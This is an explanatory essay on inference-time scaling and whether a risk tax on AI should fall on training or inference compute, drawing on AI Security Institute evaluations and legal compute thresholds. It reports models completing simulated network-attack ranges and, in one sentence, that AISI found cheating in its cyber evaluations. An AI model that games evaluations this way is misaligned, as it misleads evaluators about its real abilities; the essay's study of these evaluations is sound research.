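# Inference-time scaling and the choice between taxing AI training and taxing AI inference

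## Training, inference and taxes on risk

A tax on AI compute is a charge on the computing power an AI system uses. A government can levy it on training, when a developer builds a model, on inference, when someone runs the finished model, or on both. Many versions of the tax can raise money, but the choice matters a great deal if the aim is to price risk, that is, to make the people who build and use AI pay for the danger they create for others. A change since 2024 in how AI systems work has reopened that choice.

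### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict the next piece of text from the text it is given. These pieces, called tokens, can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Most providers bill by the token, but each company defines its own tokens, so the same prompt can produce different token counts on different models, as Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel point out in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (2026), a brief for a US tax think tank.

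Training starts with pre-training. The developer shows the model a stretch of text, has it guess the next token, and adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more likely. After trillions of repetitions the model has learned a lot about language and the world, but it only continues text. Developers then use post-training to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

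This work is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model's weights. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can carry out 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at full capacity for a week (604,800 seconds). A training run of 10^25 FLOP, the size at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, would need about 53,000 of those chips running at full capacity for a week.

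Inference means running the trained model. The weights stay fixed, and each token of output requires a little more computation. One request needs far less compute than a training run, but a popular model may serve hundreds of millions of people, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude.

### Spending more compute on one task

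Early chatbots wrote their answers one token after the next, without revising them. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, explained what has changed since in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He compared pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and extra inference to giving that employee longer to do the job.

Reasoning models use extra inference to improve their answers. OpenAI announced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. Before it answers, such a model writes reasoning tokens, in which it can try an approach, check it, drop it and start again. Everything it has written so far becomes part of its input, so later steps build on earlier ones. The user often sees only the final answer but pays for the reasoning tokens too. Reinforcement learning makes this extra writing worthwhile. The developer sets problems with checkable answers and rewards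 the attempts that end correctly, which reinforces habits that lead to correct answers, such as checking and backtracking. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's chart for o1, which shows scores on a hard mathematics test rising with more reinforcement learning and, separately, with more inference per question.

Inference-time scaling means using more compute per task to raise performance, and longer reasoning is one of three ways to do it. The operator raises the token budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may use, and the model reasons for longer. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a preview version of o3, o1's successor, wrote about as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve one puzzle that his ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes.

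Another way is to run the same model on the same problem a hundred times and keep the most common answer, or the one that passes a test. This costs roughly a hundred times as much as a single attempt, and it works best where a right answer is easy to recognise, as with a program that must run without errors.

The third way is to let an agent run for longer. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. It takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action, and a larger budget allows more of these steps. Operators can combine all three ways, for instance by launching twenty agents that each reason at length before every step.

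Ord expects extra inference to help most on tasks where someone can verify the solution and where people would also need a long time or a methodical approach. A user can therefore spend a thousand times more on a hard proof than on a simple question. Scaling up training doesn't allow this, because a larger model costs more to run on every task.

A developer pays for training once, before anyone knows how often the model will run or for what, while inference costs money every time the model runs. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord roughly estimated that someone who uses inference to get the improvement that a tenfold increase in pre-training would have brought must pay about ten times as much for each use. A tax on training would likewise be charged once, before the model's use is known, while a tax on inference would be charged on each use.

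One complication is that developers also run models to make training data. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1, and he distinguishes this inference during training from inference at deployment, which does a task for a user or operator. The chips do the same work in both cases, but the results of inference during training are incorporated into the weights of a new model.

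### How a tax can price harm

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that markets fail when the people who profit from an activity do not pay the costs it imposes on others. A corrective tax, or Pigouvian tax, charges them for those costs.

A hypothetical firm could launch five AI products, with expected profits of $100,000, $60,000, $40,000, $20,000 and $10,000. Each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $30 million of damage to outsiders, an expected harm of $30,000. Without a tax, the firm launches all five because each is profitable. With a tax of $30,000 per product, the last two would lose money, so the firm drops them. It gives up $30,000 of expected profit, and expected harm to outsiders falls by $60,000, so society is $30,000 better off counting only those two effects. The firm still launches the other three, which remain risky, because each has an expected profit greater than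 its expected harm.

The base of this tax, meaning the quantity the government taxes, is the number of products. The rate, or the charge per unit of the base, is $30,000. A rate can be a fixed sum, as it is here (a specific tax), or a percentage of the unit's value (an ad valorem tax). The base determines what the firm has an incentive to change, and a higher rate strengthens that incentive.

A tax office cannot measure expected harm directly, though, so it needs a proxy it can meter. Suppose each of the five products uses 1,000 units of compute and the government charges $30 a unit. At first nothing changes. Then the firm finds a way to run the $10,000 product on 100 units. Its tax drops to $3,000, so the firm launches it, although the expected harm is still $30,000. Suppose also that the $20,000 product was harmless from the start. It still owes $30,000, so the firm abandons it. The rate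 was right in both cases, but the tax failed because compute did not match the expected harm.

Faivre and Cen (2026) call these two failures undertaxation and overtaxation in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from Carnegie Mellon University. They also point out that a firm's switch to a substitute serves the purpose of the tax only if it lowers harm on balance, and not if it moves the harm outside the tax base.

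Setting the tax rate is also hard. It should match the harm from one more unit of the taxed activity. By catastrophic risk, Faivre and Cen mean loss of control over AI systems or severe misuse, such as making bioweapons. Both the probability and the expected damage of such events are speculative, so any government taxing this risk would have to start with a guess. That seems a reason to choose the tax base more carefully, since with a good base even a guessed rate discourages the activity that creates the risk.

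Faivre and Cen also suggest a rule for where in the chain to place the tax. A tax close to the user suits harms that grow with use, such as strain on the electricity supply. A tax on production suits irreversible harms that follow from the product's existence, and their example is unrestricted access to a frontier model without safeguards. Catastrophic risk fits both descriptions. Stolen weights are dangerous even if their owner rarely used them, while a model that needs days of reasoning to help design a pathogen becomes dangerous when someone pays for that much inference.

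### Why training compute became the usual proxy

When most progress came from larger pre-training runs, training compute looked like an unusually good measure of risk. Heim and Koessler explained why in 2024. Researchers had found scaling laws, under which a model's error in predicting text falls predictably as training compute increases. Lower error tended to go with greater ability. Greater ability raised the stakes because a skill such as finding flaws in software serves attackers as well as defenders, and because people rely more heavily on a capable model, so its failures do more harm.

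The links in that chain are all correlations, and some are stronger than others. Prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, but abilities can appear in jumps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance rose well above chance only at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring.

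Training compute also had practical advantages that were at least as important. Anyone who knows the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run can calculate it, and a cloud provider can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins and knows it before release, when a regulator can still act, whereas the number of users becomes clear only after release. Training compute also seemed hard to game, because a developer who cut it to stay below a legal limit would get a weaker, and so presumably safer, model.

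Heim and Koessler called training compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and they knew that better algorithms were steadily lowering the compute needed for any given ability. They wanted governments to use the measure as an initial filter to pick out models for closer inspection, and to base the required safeguards on tests of those models.

A tax charges every unit of compute at the same rate, with no second stage in which someone inspects the model and refunds the money if it proves harmless. The 2024 argument for using training compute as a filter therefore supports taxing training compute less strongly than it may seem to.

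Two of its assumptions also hold less well now. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning, the further training that follows, usually took about 1% as much. Ord cites reports that by 2025 xAI had used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for its Grok 4 model. The argument about gaming rested on the assumption that less training meant less ability. With inference-time scaling, a developer can train less and let the model work longer, as the invented firm did with its $10,000 product.

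### What governments tax now, and what remains to decide

No jurisdiction appears to tax training or inference compute to price catastrophic risk. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for local, state and federal government in the United States, including taxes on tokens, chips and cloud computing. Ramzanali's stated aims are to raise revenue, secure a fair contribution from AI companies, address the costs that data centres impose on their neighbours, and curb layoffs, speculative investment and concentrated power. The nearest enacted measure that Faivre and Cen describe is a Virginia tax on the electricity data centres use, whatever the computers are used for.

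The token taxes proposed in 2026 mostly aim to raise revenue and support jobs. A bill in the US House of Representatives would raise the tax rate as unemployment rises and spend the money on creating jobs (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly's bill would charge for "computational processing" (quoted in Leahey, 2026) and set up a federal trust fund for workers and communities, according to his announcement, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Among researchers, Irwin, Wu and Barez (*Position*, 2026) recommend studying an inference surcharge as a response to AI's economic risks, which they distinguish from the capability risks that most safety research addresses. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Gordon and Patel note that the tax debate does include concerns about global security, but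 they complain that lawmakers began debating which tax to adopt before settling its purpose.

What makes a good tax base depends on the tax's purpose. A finance ministry seeking revenue wants a base that changes little when taxed, whereas a corrective tax reduces harm by shrinking its base. A token tax that raised billions without changing how anyone used AI would be a good source of revenue but would not reduce risk. The 2026 bills may offer lessons about drafting and collection, but their supporters have not needed to show that using more tokens means more danger.

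A tax on AI risk could be based on training compute, inference compute or a mixture, and the choice depends on two questions. One is whether inference has become the better base. Training compute has become a weaker base, but that alone doesn't make inference the better one. Much inference is used for harmless work such as drafting emails and fixing spreadsheets, and a base that grows mainly with harmless use would repeat the mistake of taxing the harmless product.

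The other question is whether a tax on inference would discourage reasoning that makes models safer. A model may use tokens to work through its developer's policy before it responds to a doubtful request, and a second model may use more tokens to check the first. Both are examples of safety reasoning, which is inference that someone buys to make a model's behaviour safer. Written reasoning can also help an observer predict or detect a model's behaviour, a property researchers call monitorability. A per-token tax would apply to all of this reasoning at the same rate as to any other inference.

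Neither question has an answer without a measurement that comes first: how much capability an extra unit of inference buys.

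## Measuring how much capability extra inference adds

Measuring how much capability extra inference adds requires plotting a model's performance against its token budget. A single test score is not enough because it reflects only the budget the tester chose.

To plot score against token budget, a tester gives a model a set of tasks and a very large budget, and records how many tokens each run used to first reach a correct answer. Suppose four runs out of five succeed, after 200,000, 900,000, 3 million and 40 million tokens, and the fifth never does. The score is then 40% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 60% at 10 million and 80% at 100 million. A tester who stopped every run at 1 million tokens would report 40% and miss the two later successes.

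McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, write the score at budget t, over N runs, as

S(t) = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · 1[kᵢ ≤ t]

Here sᵢ is the best score that run i achieves (1 or 0 on a pass-or-fail task) and kᵢ is the number of tokens it had used by then. The bracket is 1 if the run reached that score within the budget and 0 otherwise. Such a curve can never fall, because a success still counts if the model later replaces its right answer with a wrong one.

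The budget axis normally runs in powers of ten, so a straight rising line means that every tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of points. A flat stretch means that more tokens don't raise the score. If the line is still rising where the test stops, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

OpenAI made such charts familiar in 2024, first with o1's scores on a mathematics competition and then, in December, with o3's scores on visual puzzles. Most published results are still single numbers. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of benchmark scores and found that 42 gave no token limit. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML conference, the researcher Noam Brown argued that single numbers hide trends that matter for safety, and that developers should publish curves.

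### Seven benchmarks under one protocol

McFadyen and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Their main experiment tested three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks. Each model did ten runs of every task. In five runs, it learned after each submission whether the answer was right, and in the other five it learned only that the system had saved the answer. The researchers then added earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, which covered a partly different group of models.

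The researchers used three simple techniques to let the models work for longer. They raised the budget to between 5 and 30 million tokens per run in the main experiment, ten to a thousand times the usual defaults. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, it replaced the earlier part of its record with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, a step called context compaction. The model could also submit up to 999 answers, though a second model ended the run if three answers in a row were equivalent. More elaborate methods might have raised the scores further, so the researchers treat their results as a lower bound.

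The table gives the average gain from raising the budget above the level that testers typically use. Where testers use a range, the starting point is the top of that range. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, assuming the curve is straight between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
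|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Clinical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

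TerminalBench shows little gain because the budget grew by only a little more than a third. Per tenfold increase, its slope is close to that of FrontierMath. SWE-Bench Pro is nearly flat by 16 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research programme, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these two software benchmarks by about 25%. The figures are compatible because they describe different parts of the curve. Any estimate of the gain from extra inference therefore needs to include the starting budget.

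The gains also varied widely between models. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread was 10 or 11 points either side of the average, and the FrontierMath set had only twelve tasks.

The cybersecurity results come from 71 short, self-contained exercises. All ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets above 10 million. The newest models gained most. McFadyen and colleagues ranked the models by release date and by how steeply their performance rose with more tokens, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. The same correlation was 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Most of the progress between generations came from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. On four of the six benchmarks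 compared, newer models also needed fewer tokens for tasks they could solve, but the savings were uneven.

The capability gained from a tenfold increase in inference differs between subjects, and in cybersecurity it has been growing with each model release. This makes it harder to tax tokens according to how dangerous they are, because a tax office couldn't rely on a fixed estimate of the gain.

### Longer operations on simulated networks

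Short exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also built two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model must complete an entire operation. The Last Ones simulates a company's network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish The Last Ones. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it finished in three of ten runs with up to 100 million tokens each, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in two of ten runs and also averaged about 22 steps.

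AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* updated these results and included a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 now finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs. Ten runs are too few to rank models this close together. For three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

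The effect of the budget is clearer than the ranking. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions. AISI found that the first Mythos checkpoint was still improving at 100 million tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, the newer checkpoint levelled off before 100 million, at an average that was high but still short of all 32 steps.

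Neither range had active defenders or penalised a model for setting off alarms, and AISI limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks. AISI also announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some recorded successes may reflect shortcuts rather than the skill being tested.

These runs are cheap compared with expert labour. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token run costs roughly $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the weights of the last two. The same number of tokens therefore costs about 71 times as much on Opus as on DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the models did not make equal progress. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older.

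Because failed runs also cost money, Irregular, a security firm that works with AISI, proposes counting cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each run costs $85 and three in ten succeed, each success costs about $283. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, cost per success is high at small token budgets, where almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as extra tokens go into runs that have already gone wrong. A user who watches costs would stop near the budget where cost per success is lowest, well before more tokens stop helping.

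### The log-linear rule

AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used per attempt: each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. As a formula,

S = a + b · log₁₀(C)

where S is the success rate in percentage points, C is the number of tokens, b is the slope and a sets the height of the line. Multiplying C by ten adds exactly 1 to log₁₀(C), so it adds b to S, whatever the starting point.

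Two points determine the line. To illustrate the danger of small budgets, AISI described a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget rises 25-fold, and log₁₀(25) is about 1.398, so b = 25 / 1.398 ≈ 17.9 points. Putting the first point into the formula gives a ≈ −107.7. The fitted line is therefore success rate (%) ≈ −107.7 + 17.9 × log₁₀(tokens).

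| Token budget | Success rate on the line | Gain from the last step (points) | Extra tokens for that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5.0% | | |
| 20 million | 22.9% | 17.9 | 18 million |
| 200 million | 40.8% | 17.9 | 180 million |
| 2 billion | 58.6% | 17.9 | 1.8 billion |

Each tenfold increase in the token budget C adds the same gain, b, but takes ten times as many extra tokens as the one before. The gain from one more token is b / (2.303 · C), which shrinks as the budget grows. Another million tokens adds about 3.1 points at a budget of 2 million but less than 0.2 at 50 million, although a flat tax per token would charge the same for both.

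The line can't hold at every budget, because it gives a success rate of −13% at 200,000 tokens and more than 100% beyond about 410 billion. Real curves stay near zero until the budget is large enough for the easiest tasks, then climb, and flatten when few tasks are left to solve. AISI suggests that the curve climbs because tasks differ in the minimum compute they need, so each larger budget lets the model solve more of them. If those minimums are spread evenly over the powers of ten, the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic axis.

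Two points also can't establish the shape of the curve between or beyond them. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) provides a better check because it tests four agent systems on four benchmarks, at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It scores solutions with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The baseline for comparison is independent attempts. The best of a hundred attempts beats the best of ten others with odds of ten to one, so making ten times as many attempts always adds 400 points. The agents, which build on their own earlier work, kept improving over the whole range, but the gain from each tenfold increase in budget peaked and then declined. Past a certain budget, starting from scratch added more than continuing. On this evidence, the log-linear rule is closer to an upper limit on an agent's gains at very large budgets than to a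 forecast of them.

How fast returns diminish also depends on what is measured. AISI converts its scores into time horizons. A model's 80% horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon of the best models on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14, a sevenfold increase for twenty times the tokens. If the relation is a power law, the horizon grows as the token budget to the power 0.65, so each tenfold increase in tokens multiplies the horizon by about 4.5. The same increase adds a fixed amount to the success rate. Diminishing returns should therefore reassure a government less if it worries about how long an operation an AI system can sustain than if it looks at average scores.

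Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why spending on inference rises. Models may be doing larger tasks, which need more tokens and would also cost more to give to a person, or they may be using more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second is inference-time scaling in the strict sense, so higher spending on tokens does not by itself show that inference-time scaling has occurred.

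AISI examined the first reason directly by comparing human working time with the fewest tokens any agent needed on 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. The fitted relation is close to proportional, with each doubling of task length multiplying the tokens by between 1.6 and 2. AISI's rounded examples, thousands of tokens for a minute's work and millions for an hour's, imply a much steeper rise, so the direction of the relation is more reliable than its exact rate. For much longer tasks, AISI cites a test by the research group Epoch AI in which a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens while rebuilding a piece of software, which would have taken an engineer weeks.

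### What a unit of training is worth in inference

If more training and more inference both raise performance, a developer can swap one for the other. The exchange rate is the amount of extra inference that makes up for a given cut in training compute. Writing T for training compute and C for inference on the task, a simple version of the relation is

S = a + b · log₁₀(C) + d · log₁₀(T)

Suppose performance rises by d for each tenfold increase in training compute and by b for each tenfold increase in inference compute, C. After a tenfold cut in training compute, performance stays the same if log₁₀(C) rises by d/b. If the two slopes are equal, that requires ten times as much inference compute. If the training slope is twice as steep, it requires a hundred times as much.

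The standard estimate comes from Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, which Epoch AI published in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They studied five techniques for trading training compute against inference compute. Their rule of thumb was that each technique could save about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more inference. They warned that the results varied too much between techniques and subjects to give precise figures. Ord restates the estimate in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, saying that ten times as much inference on a task often helps as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training.

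*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a newer paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, compares models of different training compute on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 inference tokens, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. The paper describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within the 2023 range.

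The same number of tokens can take different amounts of compute. A model trained with less compute is usually smaller, and compute per token grows with model size, at least while the text being processed is short. If the smaller model had a third as many weights, 14 times the tokens would take less than 5 times the compute. The exchange rate would then be much more favorable to a developer who trains less, and under a tax on tokens that developer would pay about three times as much per unit of compute as a rival with the bigger model.

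Developers can substitute inference compute for training compute only over a limited range. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, this range often spans a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns outside it. MIRI also found that scaling up inference has limits at any given level of training. No inference budget would let a model from 2020 do what Mythos Preview does. The exchange rate describes how far a developer can move from a given mix of training and inference compute. Most of the evidence for it comes from question-answering and older techniques, with little from long agent runs.

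### How the measurement can mislead

The most common error is to test every model at one small budget. AISI does this deliberately on its narrow cyber tasks, capping each model at 2.5 million tokens so that models from different years can be compared. In February 2026, results from this method suggested that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate…* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. The cap therefore understates both each model's ability and how fast ability is growing.

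Evidence from older models also understates how much extra inference helps now. AISI found that before November 2025, many models plateaued early because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, so extra budget mostly added cost. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the main experiment, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off sooner than their successors. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are no longer the newest models either, so their results may also be out of date.

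A plateau also needs a definition. McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget and compute

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2)

which turns the final gain into points per tenfold increase. They call growth weak if g is below 1. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.301, a curve that rises from 60% to 60.4% over the last doubling still counts as growing, at 1.3 points per tenfold increase. "Still improving" can thus describe a gain too small for anyone to pay for.

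Some plateaus come from how the model is tested. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, between 92% and 100% of unsolved runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating itself, long before it ran out of tokens. Organising the work differently might have helped it make progress. Tests can also be too easy. With only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite every time, so a larger budget could not raise its score on them, even if it greatly improved the model's performance on other tasks.

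Performance improves much faster with extra inference when answers can be checked. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it didn't. A small experiment in *Interaction Scaling* (2026) shows the same pattern with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on fifteen hard coding tasks. As the budget rose from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, reasoning alone improved from 60% to 73%, and picking the best of several attempts stayed near 80%. An agent that revised its work in response to feedback improved from 58% to 93%, and reached at least 97.8% at 20,000 tokens. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) shows theoretically that the advantage of methods that can verify answers over those that can't grows with the budget, and supports this with experiments on mathematics problems.

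When nobody can check the answer, an inference-scaling curve may overstate what a user would get. McFadyen and colleagues score each run by its best submission, even when the model could not know which one that was. Scoring the first or last submission instead lowered results on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Splitting the budget among ten independent runs raised the HealthBench result from 50% to 78% under pass-or-fail scoring, but this counts a success if any of the ten runs is good enough, and a patient would still have to know which answer to trust. Code can often be run and proofs can be checked, so the measured gains in those subjects are closer to what a user can obtain.

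The last problem is the token count. AISI's budgets include input as well as output, and much of an agent's input is repeated, because at every step the model receives the record of everything it has done so far. Providers often store the processed text so that the chips needn't repeat all the work, and list it as cached tokens, but a simple total counts those tokens the same as new reasoning.

An agent that adds 1,000 tokens to its record at each step will, after 100 steps, have produced 100,000 new tokens and reread 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 99) = 4.95 million old ones. After 200 steps, it will have produced twice as many and reread about four times as many. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of scientific judgement, token use often grew more than proportionally when the number of messages an agent could send was raised from 15 to 30 or 50, partly because of repeated context updates. Compaction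 slows this growth but doesn't stop it. With a record of close to 130,000 tokens, an agent would use up a 10-million-token budget in about 77 calls, however little it wrote in each.

Counting reread text changes the slope of the curve as well as the total. While the record keeps growing, total tokens rise with the square of the number of steps, so a tenfold increase in the total corresponds to only about 3.2 times as much new work. A curve that gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in total tokens would gain about 20 for every tenfold increase in new ones. To measure how much extra reasoning helps, a tester has to count newly written tokens separately from the text the model rereads.

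## Finding out what a tax on training compute would miss

No government taxes training compute, but several have laws that use it to decide which AI models need extra oversight. Legislators had to define which computations count as training for those laws. A tax would need the same definition, so the laws give a rough idea of what it would cover and miss.

### What the legal thresholds count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of such models must test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The threshold applies to the running total of compute used in pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both the Act and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on it also include the compute a developer spends on synthetic data, which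 is text that one model writes for another to learn from.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. The law's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier-model laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws, which all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

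President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Measure | Threshold (FLOP) | Includes post-training? | Includes synthetic data? | Includes inference at deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
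| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Yes | Not mentioned in the definition | No |
| US executive order (revoked) | 10^26 | Yes | No | No |

None of the three totals includes the compute that users consume when they run a finished model. But Ord notes that the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements, obliges them to take inference compute into account later, when they assess a model. A developer therefore can't test a reasoning model with its reasoning switched off and report that it is harmless. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if its training compute is below 10^25 FLOP. Ord observes that SB 53 doesn't allow for a capability-based threshold like this.

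These European provisions let an official correct a misleading FLOP count, the kind of second stage that a tax lacks.

### Two models below the thresholds

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1. R1 matched o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and its estimated training compute was about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 35% of the European threshold and 3.5% of the Californian one.

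A simple calculation gives nearly the same figure. Training takes about six operations for each weight the model uses on each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, uses 37 billion weights per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning added about a fifth to the pre-training compute of R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek built on the same base. This brings the total to about 3.9 × 10^24, still less than half of the European threshold. Over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 10% to 71%. Its answers also became much longer, so some of the improvement came from extra inference.

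If a government charged $10 million for every 10^25 FLOP of training, DeepSeek would owe about $3.5 million for R1. A developer that reached the same ability with an older method and 10^26 FLOP would owe $100 million. If the tax exempted everything below 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek would owe nothing. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so anyone with enough chips can run the model without paying or notifying the company.

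OpenAI's o1 raises a similar problem. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 by teaching GPT-4o, an ordinary chatbot model, to reason, and that this took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. In its high-effort setting, o1 scored 77% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems, up from 50%. Epoch AI estimates that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. A tax on training compute would apply the same rate per FLOP to both uses.

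Ord's example is hypothetical and more extreme. He imagines a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual inference and so performs like a model trained with 10^27. At the rate above, its developer would owe $1 million, while the developer of the model trained with 10^27 would owe $1 billion.

By Ord's exchange rate, each tenfold increase in inference is worth 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. A 10,000-fold increase (four tenfold increases) is therefore worth between 3^4 = 81 and 10^4 = 10,000 times as much. At the low end, the smaller model performs like one trained with 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below California's. At the high end, it performs like one trained with 10^28 FLOP. Ord's figure of 10^27 falls between them. All these figures assume that the model's performance doesn't plateau before inference has increased 10,000-fold.

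If an ordinary chatbot answer costs one cent, an answer that uses 10,000 times as much inference costs $100. That is far too expensive for a popular chatbot that answers a hundred million questions a day, but cheap for someone who needs help with one dangerous task. Ord expects the danger to appear first where very large budgets are spent on a small number of important tasks.

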